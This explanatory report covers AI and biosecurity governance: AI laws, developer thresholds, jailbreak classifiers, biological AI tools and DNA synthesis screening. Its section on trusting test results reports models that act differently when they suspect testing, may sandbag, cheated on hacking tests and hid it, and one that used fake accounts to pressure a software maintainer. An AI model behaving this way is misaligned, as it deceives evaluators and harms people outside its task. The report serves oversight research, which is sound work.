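The EU's AI Act has the strongest binding rules. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Ten thousand H100s could do that in about a month at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model (including by attacking it), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

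The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. A developer that signs it has to study at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against that limit, and normally brings in outside evaluators. It has to send the Commission's AI Office a report by the time it releases the model, but it does not have to wait for a reply.

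Signing the code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The EU doesn't require approval before a model is released, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, fine its developer, and order the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market.

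California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, and its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters for unreleased systems such as Anthropic's Model 2. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it does not require any particular test or forbid the release of a model that does badly in testing.

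New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ calculations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
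| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No | No |

A million-dollar fine matters less to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars than the embarrassment of breaking a published promise, so the state laws work mainly by giving journalists, investors and courts a document to hold the company to. This is weaker than a safety standard, but it got some developers to write down their policies.

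Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override such laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ban on state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that it considered too burdensome, and the department later joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. In June 2026 a bipartisan group circulated a draft bill that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Neither an executive order nor a draft bill can cancel a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling.

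Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they offer chatbots to the Chinese public. National guidelines call for testing the model on thousands of questions, but most of these concern political and other forbidden content, so the process provides little evidence of whether a model could help someone make a virus. Developers who only publish their model weights abroad largely avoid the process.

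### Developers' own thresholds

Most of these laws let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. The largest developers have policies that list specific capabilities and the precautions each one requires. Anthropic's two biological thresholds are typical. One is for models that could help people who have basic training, and the other is for models that could replace world-leading specialists. OpenAI calls its levels "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels".

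When a model crosses the lower threshold, the company usually has to add safeguards before release and guard the weights more closely. Companies often take these precautions before they are sure that a model has crossed it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

The most important safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that reads the user's messages and the model's answer as it appears. It estimates how likely the exchange is to help with a weapon and cuts the answer off if the estimate is too high. In a test that Anthropic published in January 2025, classifiers reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also rejected 0.38 per cent more ordinary requests and needed almost a quarter more computing power.

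Even a small error rate produces many false alarms at scale. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and 100 of them involve someone seeking a weapon. A classifier that catches 95 of these and wrongly flags 0.4 per cent of the rest would produce about 400,000 false alarms a day. The company can't investigate so many people, so it looks for accounts that trigger the classifier repeatedly and closes the worst. It also offers biologists a version with fewer restrictions after checking who they are and where they work, though a spy with a real university post could pass these checks.

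A company can also change its own policy. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. That may be true, but thresholds are most needed when competition pushes companies to take risks, and a threshold that is relaxed because of competition doesn't restrain them then.

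### Can anyone trust the results?

Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. Anthropic found that in about 29 per cent of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. In one test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the share was 96 per cent, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The two figures come from different tests, so they don't measure a trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless concludes that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening, some faster than expected.

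A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real customer, which makes tests of behavior less reliable. Tests of ability are more reliable, because knowing about the test doesn't help a model solve a problem that is too hard for it. But a model could fail on purpose and hide an ability the testers were looking for.

Models can also cheat on tests, which can make them look more capable than they are. In July 2026, UK AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks and found that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Test results can therefore overstate a model's capabilities as well as understate them.

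Testing can be dangerous too. That same month, UK AISI gave models internet access during a hacking test, to match the tools a real attacker would have, and some of them acted against people outside the test. AISI (2026) disclosed that Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This caused no real-world harm. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

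UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and redesigned some of them, and by 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause shows a practical limit on government testing. For about two months, the best-funded public laboratory could not fully test some of the abilities that most worried officials.

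The incidents also produced one of the better replies to the problem that models can recognise tests, which has made good results less reassuring. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the British test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would hurt real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

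Researchers can also make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations, or search inside the model for signals linked to recognising a test. When Anthropic suppressed such signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Finding or suppressing these signals requires access to the model's weights, which government testers don't usually have. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that tests before release remain necessary but should no longer be the main form of control. It prefers releasing models in stages, monitoring how people use them, and making developers renew their authorisation regularly.

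### Weights that anyone can download

Classifiers and account checks run on the developer's servers, so they can't stop misuse by someone who has downloaded the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Users can also remove the refusals trained into an open model, which is why CAISI treats its safeguard scores for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Until recently, open models were also much weaker. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

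Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available for download in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model matched Anthropic's restricted June model on three new cyber ranges, though neither finished the hardest one. The testers didn't need a jailbreak because the model refused none of their requests. Each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

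The restrictions on Mythos 5 therefore gave defenders about five months. This fits UK AISI's July estimate that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Five months was useful for repairing software, but it may help less in biology, because a vaccine usually takes longer to develop.

The laws apply unevenly to open models. The EU's safety duties apply to an open-weight model above the threshold if its developer offers it in Europe, but withdrawing the model from the market would not delete copies already downloaded. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, far below the level at which SB 53's main duties apply. Supporters of open models argue that users benefit from running them privately and that independent researchers can study their safety. For most models, these benefits outweigh the danger, but a dangerous ability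 may be discovered only after a model is published.

### Should testing be compulsory?

The most direct proposal in Congress is a bill that senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would bar developers from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

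*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argues against compulsory government tests, warning that they would slow American developers and could help large companies shut out open-source competitors. It accepts that standard tests would be useful, but favors letting the market develop them. A 30-day delay is probably tolerable, since closed models lead in hacking by about four to seven months. The worry about competition is more serious, but a high training threshold would exempt nearly all small developers.

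Licensing goes further because it would let the government refuse permission to release a model. Officials could have held back a model like Mythos openly, under published rules, instead of by informal objection. But licensing decisions would depend on tests, and current tests can miss dangerous behaviour. CAISI could hardly judge every leading model on its present budget. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also suggests how an administration might use a licence against a company it disliked. Requiring developers to submit to tests and publish a summary of the results carries less of that risk, and would cover any developer that now refuses to take part.

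Liability rules would let the company decide whether to release a model but make it pay for any damage the model caused. California's SB 1047 would have let the state sue developers whose models caused mass casualties or very large losses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The EU dropped a planned directive on AI liability in 2025. However, its new product liability rules treat software as a product and make its maker liable for harm from defects. Member states had to adopt those rules by 9 December 2026.

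The threat of lawsuits works best for frequent, moderate harms, where courts can trace the cause and companies can afford to pay. After an engineered epidemic, though, victims would struggle to prove which model had helped the attacker, and the damage could exceed everything the developer owned. Compulsory insurance would help a little, because an insurer would want test results before covering a model, but insurers cap what they pay.

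## What is done about AI tools made for biology and the data they learn from?

Few binding rules apply to AI tools made for biology. The laws on powerful models cover almost none of them, and a July 2026 US policy on dangerous research does not cover most computer-only work. Some developers have kept data on dangerous viruses out of training. This makes a model less capable with those viruses, as intended, but if the developer publishes the weights, other people can restore the ability with further training. Several research groups therefore want controls on the most sensitive data before any developer gets it.

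### Why rules for chatbots don't fit

A biological AI tool typically takes in a genetic sequence or a protein structure and returns a sequence, a structure or a score. A vaccine researcher might use such a tool to predict which mutations would help a virus escape a vaccine, and someone who wanted the vaccine to fail could enter the same request. The user has no conversation with the tool that might reveal a motive, and the tool isn't trained to refuse requests as chatbots are.

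Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveys 1,196 models released since September 2024, most of them developed by universities. About 58 per cent of the models come with the code needed to run them, 46 per cent with their training data and 23 per cent with their weights. Fewer than 4 per cent are available only through a programming interface, where developers could check users or block requests.

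Most of these tools are also cheap to train. Where developers report the computing used, it ranges from about 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ calculations. A single H100 could do the smallest of these training runs in about four minutes, and the largest are still about a hundred times smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. Even Evo 2, one of the biggest, falls below the thresholds in current laws:

| Rule | Threshold (calculations) | Evo 2's training |
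|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 23% of the threshold |
| California and New York laws | 10²⁶ | 2% of the threshold |
| Biden's 2023 order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | 22 times the threshold |

Peppin et al. (2025) point out that the last of these rules, the only one designed for biology, disappeared when Trump revoked the order. The surviving laws have other gaps. The AI Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, and the main duties in California's law apply only to large companies.

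Lowering the thresholds would catch more tools, but not necessarily the dangerous ones. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well computing power predicts the risk from a biological tool. Epoch AI thinks a lack of good data holds these models back more than a lack of computing power does. If so, a small model trained on the right laboratory measurements could be more dangerous than a much larger one, and regulators would need another way to find it.

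### Which tools are risky?

In 2025, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to assess the misuse risk of AI biology tools with their Global Risk Index. They found 1,131 tools, shortlisted 367 that might have leading abilities and assessed 57 in eight categories, according to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026). They scored each of the 57 on what someone could misuse it for and how mature and available it was.

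In RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, assessors recommended action on 13 tools, which they rated red, and rated another 15 amber. Several of the red tools had capabilities such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic virus escape immunity. More than 60 per cent of the red tools (at least eight) were open source.

Red tools made up 23 per cent of the 57, but this share doesn't apply to biological tools in general, because the assessors chose tools with advanced abilities that covered a variety of tasks. The ratings also don't replace testing, and Zakaria recommends urgently testing the priority tools in more depth. RAND is building an observatory to rate new tools as they appear, with a calculator that developers can use to assess their own.

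Epoch AI covered far more tools in less depth. It used language models to sort through roughly 34,000 papers and extract details, while people reviewed 72 notable models and every reported safeguard. Only 3.2 per cent of all the models it covered had any documented safeguard. Excluding the leading chatbots, the share was 1.4 per cent, or about 17 models.

That sounds worse than it is, since a tool for designing industrial enzymes may not need a safeguard. The red tools that anyone can download are a better reason for concern. Epoch AI also found that about one in five models were adapted from an existing one, and that 58 of them used ESM-2, a family of protein models. Safeguards in a few base models could therefore affect many later tools, although it is too late to add them to ESM-2, whose weights are already public.

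### Leaving dangerous viruses out of training

The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, removed viral data from the version they published. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that both omissions had the intended effect. ESM3 became noticeably worse on tests involving viruses, and Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people. Evo 2 remained useful for medicine. It can reportedly predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether mutations in a gene linked to breast cancer are harmful, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*.

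Leaving out viral data gave limited protection once the weights were public. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, which improved its predictions about viruses outside its training data. CSIS reports that users had already restored missing viral data to the first version of Evo in the same way.

These experiments show that leaving data out is only a modest obstacle when both the weights and the missing data are public. Leaving data out should work much better for a model that stays on the developer's servers. The experiments measured predictions on a computer, so they don't show that the retrained model could design a working human virus.

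Retraining a model takes some skill, which chatbots may soon provide. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, warns that general AI agents can already run some biological tools and may help users restore abilities that developers removed. But users instruct an agent in words, so the company running it has a chance to refuse a request, which the maker of the biological tool never had. That chance is lost with open-weight agents, which users can run themselves.

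### Controlling the data

The same experiments suggest that controlling viral data could limit what models learn. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a 2025 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where geneticists had agreed on early safety rules for their field. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five levels of control:

| Level | Data | Who could use it |
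|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | Basic sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users whose downloads the provider records |
| 2 | Data relevant to animal pandemics, such as which species a virus can infect | Users who have proved their identity |
| 3 | Data on how human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Users with approval for a specific purpose, in a secure system |
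| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than natural ones | Users screened in advance, in a secure system |

In the secure systems, researchers would send their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and staff would check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY already does this with English health records. The drawback for scientists is that they could not download the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. Nobody has yet used such a system for large-scale AI training, which would need expensive computers.

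Restricting access to data can also delay research. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, the committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and scientists have complained of arbitrary refusals that are nearly impossible to appeal. To avoid these problems, Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear technical rules, with fixed deadlines and a right of appeal. The rules would cover private companies as well as grant recipients. They also want Congress to pay for a shared secure system so that small laboratories can comply.

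The plan covers only new data, so viral sequences already in public databases would stay there. It therefore assumes that models need new laboratory measurements linking genetic changes to a virus's behaviour. These measurements are expensive and few laboratories can produce them, so they are easier to control than software. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses function from sequences alone. If these models keep improving, controls on new measurements will achieve much less.

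*Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 paper from Harvard University's Belfer Center, recommended creating a federal office to oversee biological data and restricting access to the most sensitive datasets. It also recommended requiring developers to disclose more about their training data. University teams that already publish their data could do this easily, but a drug company might have to reveal trade secrets.

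Congress has also considered a bill that would direct NIST to set standards for making biological datasets ready for AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Making data easier to use is compatible with guarding against misuse, since well-labelled data is easier to sort by risk, but a programme that only improved the data would also help people who want to misuse it.

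### Controlling the tools

NTI, an American non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes "managed access" to biological AI tools, in which developers rate a tool's risk, offer different levels of access and verify that users are legitimate. A low-risk tool could stay open for anyone to download, while a high-risk one might run only on the developer's server.

A university laboratory would have to keep running a server and checking users long after the grant that paid for the tool has ended. Users would find it harder to modify the tool and might have to send unpublished designs to a rival's computer. Scientists at little-known institutions would probably have the most trouble proving they are legitimate.

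CSIS wants CAISI to test the most advanced biological tools, including non-commercial ones. The Belfer Center would go further. For models above set levels of computing power and biological ability, it would require testing before release, monitoring for misuse and incident reports. Testing a published tool requires almost no work from its developer, because CAISI can download it. A compulsory test before release could delay a scientific paper, and a small team, such as three graduate students, has no staff to handle the paperwork.

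These tools are also harder to test than chatbots, because nobody can safely make a dangerous design to see whether it works. Testers have to use harmless organisms or compare a tool's predictions with known results. CAISI's small budget would cover little of this testing. A separate Belfer Center report suggests using licensed private auditors for frontier models, but few university teams could afford one.

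The Belfer Center accepts that regulation brings compliance costs and wants to offset them with tax credits, protection from lawsuits and priority access to federal test facilities. Tax credits would do little for universities, which pay little tax, but access to test facilities could help them.

It also recommends making biosafety and biosecurity compliance a condition of federal research funding. This condition would reach the universities that build most biological tools, but would add more forms and committees. It would also miss many of the most influential tools, because companies are far more prominent among Epoch AI's 72 notable models.

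### The July 2026 research policy

The US government already attaches such conditions to laboratory work. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the White House published on 28 July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The policy defines this as research that involves a biological agent, could seriously harm society, and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it evade vaccines or detection, and recreating an extinct agent.

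*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the research. Scientists must attest in writing whether their project could fall under the ban, and a single independent body reviews borderline cases, ideally within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations that a project is not covered. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

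The ban does not cover work done only on a computer, even if it produces designs for new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person "of concern". The policy applies once a laboratory plans to make one of the designs. A university can therefore use a federal grant to train a model that predicts how a virus might escape vaccines, and publish the weights, but it can't use the grant to build that virus. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House's science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, which falls well short of banning its use in hazardous projects.

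It is less clear whether universities must still review computer-only projects. The policy directs them to assess all life sciences research, which it defines to include bioinformatics, and counts dangerous information as a possible harm. Cautious universities may review these projects anyway.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) suggested that Congress extend federal oversight of risky research to computer-only work and the private sector. The federal policy strongly encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar checks, but the White House acknowledges that banning the research everywhere would require a new law.

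There is a good case for the exemption, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone and most computational biology is harmless. But the exemption assumes that the rules will cover whoever makes the design, and a person who downloads a published model may not depend on federal grants. In that case, the next obstacle is the company that makes the DNA.

Scientists have objected more to the laboratory rules. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. About half of the 40 projects paused since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

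Agencies had until 17 November to explain how they would apply the policy. In late November, Harvard Medical School was still telling researchers to watch for guidance, and the paused projects had not resumed. If officials applied similarly broad definitions to software, universities would have to guess which protein models might one day contribute to something dangerous.

### Would restrictions do more harm than good?

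The same data and tools help protect people from disease. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes AI as promising for detecting and investigating outbreaks. A model trained on little data about human viruses is also less useful for making vaccines against them. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that their plan leaves most data free and would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a major outbreak. Lifting restrictions then would help during an epidemic, but vaccine researchers do much of their work before one starts.

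Critics also doubt that the danger is large enough to justify the cost. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI-generated designs may not work, and *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence* (Hattab, 2026) says the size of AI's effect on misuse is contested. It recommends that researchers and their institutions assess the risks of their own projects, which costs less than licensing and can start immediately. But scientists who want to publish first have a reason to understate the risks of their own work.

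Supporters of controls answer that nobody can recall data or weights after publication, so waiting for proof could mean acting too late. This is true, but the same argument could justify restricting almost anything. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), written by some of the researchers behind the data levels, argued for overseeing only a narrow class of models because controlling a vast range of AI research would probably do more harm than good. Oversight could reasonably start with the 13 red tools.

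Restrictions in one country may move the work elsewhere. Zakaria counted tools from 76 countries, and the 57 tools examined most closely came from 24 countries. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their plan can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

Open science is the hardest value to reconcile with controls, because other scientists need a model's data and weights to check its results. Controls on data could let developers publish weights with less worry by making it hard to get the measurements needed to restore a dangerous ability. This is no longer possible for abilities that a model can learn from sequences already online.

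## How do governments keep dangerous DNA from being made to order?

Governments mostly rely on the companies that make DNA to check orders and the customers who place them. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily since the late 2000s, but the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom do not yet require it of every supplier. In November 2026 the White House told laboratories with federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that pass government checks, a rule that takes full effect in October 2027. Buyers without federal funding can still use suppliers that check neither orders nor customers.

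### What happens to an order

A customer orders DNA by uploading a sequence, written in four chemical letters called nucleotides, to a supplier's website. The supplier's machines then join the nucleotides in that order. Most customers want the DNA for vaccines, diagnostic tests or other ordinary research. But *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* notes that synthetic DNA and RNA are unique among commercial laboratory supplies, because someone with standard laboratory skills can use them to create a pathogen without a living sample. Securing existing stocks of a virus therefore doesn't stop someone from making it with ordered DNA.

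A supplier that screens its orders typically works through these steps:

1. Software divides the order into short stretches and compares each one with a large database of known sequences.
2. If the closest match is a sequence of concern, meaning one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order.
3. A specialist reviews the flagged part and decides whether it could really do harm.
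4. The supplier verifies who the customer is, where they work and why they need the sequence.
5. The supplier fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

The software looks for the closest match because related organisms share many genes. A gene from a harmless bacterium may closely resemble one from a dangerous relative, and a cruder comparison would flag both. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes the ideal as a "rule-out" test, which clears an order only if it can show with high confidence that the sequence is safe. Current software doesn't meet this standard because it can rule out only known dangers and their close variants. It also flags some harmless genes from regulated organisms.

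NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* reports that suppliers handle the same order differently. In June 2025 the agency ordered DNA that included short sections of the smallpox and mpox viruses to develop diagnostic tests. The first supplier flagged the smallpox section and questioned NIST before going ahead. NIST then tried other suppliers. Of twelve orders, nine led to some follow-up. The other three went straight through because the supplier did not screen, judged the sequence safe or recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. A government laboratory is about the easiest customer to approve, so the exercise is little evidence of how the same companies would treat an unknown customer.

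### Why most alarms are false

As with the classifiers on chatbots, even accurate screening software produces mostly false alarms, because almost everyone who orders DNA is harmless. Suppose that suppliers receive a million orders and that ten of them are malicious. The software catches 95 per cent of the malicious orders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

- malicious orders flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
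- harmless orders flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flagged order in 1,050 is malicious, so refusing every flagged order would cut off thousands of legitimate researchers. The supplier can't identify the malicious orders by studying the sequences more closely, because a vaccine developer and an attacker might order the same gene.

Customer checks can separate malicious orders from harmless ones. Suppose they clear 99 per cent of the harmless customers and raise doubts about 90 per cent of the malicious ones. That leaves about 100 harmless orders and eight or nine malicious ones, so roughly one in 13 is malicious, and staff can investigate that many orders properly. The checks are weakest against insiders. The government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters had a real job in biodefence and would probably have passed.

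The rates in this example are realistic, at least for suppliers that volunteer to be tested. Since August 2025, NIST has provided a set of 1,000 sequences each month and graded suppliers on 200 dangerous and 200 harmless ones. In July 2026 the median supplier caught 96.75 per cent of the dangerous sequences, and the median accuracy across both kinds was 97.88 per cent. A supplier with both of those scores would have wrongly flagged about two of the 200 harmless sequences, or 1 per cent.

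The pass mark allows far more false alarms than missed threats. A supplier must catch more than 95 per cent of the dangerous sequences but needs an overall accuracy of only 75 per cent, so it could wrongly flag nearly 90 of the 200 harmless ones and still pass. Putting detection first is sensible for a security test, but it leaves suppliers with the burden of false alarms and gives them a reason to prefer software that flags less.

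A longer list of dangerous sequences makes reviewing flagged orders harder. *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening* found that also flagging harmful sequences outside the US government's list of regulated pathogens and toxins, as federal guidance recommends, produced 4.5 times as many flags. If the same ratio held in the example above, reviewers would face 45,000 flagged orders instead of 10,000. Some of the extra flags would be for real dangers that the shorter list misses.

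### From voluntary checks to a federal rule

Concern about synthetic DNA grew after 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. Private groups had developed screening software by the middle of the decade, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2006 a journalist at the *Guardian* bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that did not vet the order adequately. Leading suppliers then formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed on common rules for checking sequences and customers. The US health department published voluntary guidance in 2010 and broadened it in 2023.

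According to Mehta and Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, major suppliers commonly screened their orders by 2024, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Suppliers also compiled their own lists of dangerous sequences, which created a risk that a customer refused by one company would try another, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology obtained pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 36 of 38 suppliers, which suggests that voluntary screening was much weaker than the industry's rules implied.

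President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to the first screening requirement tied to funding. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screened orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the office's two planned stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers would check sequences of 200 nucleotides or more against lists of regulated pathogens and toxins. From 13 October 2026, they would check sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, cover harmful sequences from unlisted organisms and look for short pieces that someone could join into a dangerous sequence. Suppliers largely certified their own compliance.

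President Trump interrupted this plan on 5 May 2025, nine days after the first deadline. In Executive Order 14292, he gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, with stronger enforcement. He also wanted to extend screening to research without federal funding. The office missed its August 2025 deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, the health department's ASPR promised a replacement in a notice on its page about the old rules, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, but gave no date. Suppliers considering new software had little idea which standard it would have to meet.

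### What the November 2026 policy requires

The replacement, NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and anyone they pass the money to, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from "Adherent Suppliers". The health department will publish a list of these companies with help from the agriculture department, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* by CITI Program, a research training provider.

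To get on the list, a supplier must send orders of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener that NIST has verified. A screener is an organisation that runs the comparison with dangerous sequences. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep its screening records for at least eight years. NTI compares these requirements with the earlier framework in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from which most of this table comes:

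| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that screening works | Mostly suppliers' own statements | NIST verifies screeners and runs mock attacks on screeners and suppliers |
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Choice of method | Suppliers chose their own software | NIST maintains the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them |
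| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Suppliers report unresolved concerns, and screeners report flagged orders directly |

Testing by NIST is probably the most important change. A supplier that certifies itself may believe that its software works, but the customer has no way to check. Mock attacks can reveal failures at any stage, such as a reviewer clearing orders too quickly or a sales department accepting a false address.

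Benchtop machines make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. Under the new policy, each machine needs permission for every job, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified. This goes further than anything Congress is about to require for AI chips and is close to the on-chip licence that lawmakers left out of the Chip Security Act. A laboratory could lose a day's work if the screener's service fails, but that is much less serious than a foreign government being able to shut down a data centre.

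The policy covers only new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that many older ones remain in use and that the government only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins (summarised in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

If screeners reported every flagged order in the earlier example directly to the FBI, agents would have to search about 10,000 reports to find nine or ten malicious orders, and thousands of innocent scientists would end up in federal files. NTI says that NIST will standardise the procedures and timelines for reporting. Those procedures will need to distinguish an order that merely matched the list from one that a reviewer could not explain.

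An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, the same maximum as under the July 2026 policy on dangerous research. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The White House also tied compliance to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Universities are therefore likely to have purchasing departments choose suppliers instead of individual scientists. The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, ending in about the second week of October 2027.

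### Buyers the policy does not reach

The policy binds federally funded scientists, whom universities and funding agencies already supervise, but not privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. People planning an attack are unlikely to seek federal grants, so the policy probably won't cover them. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

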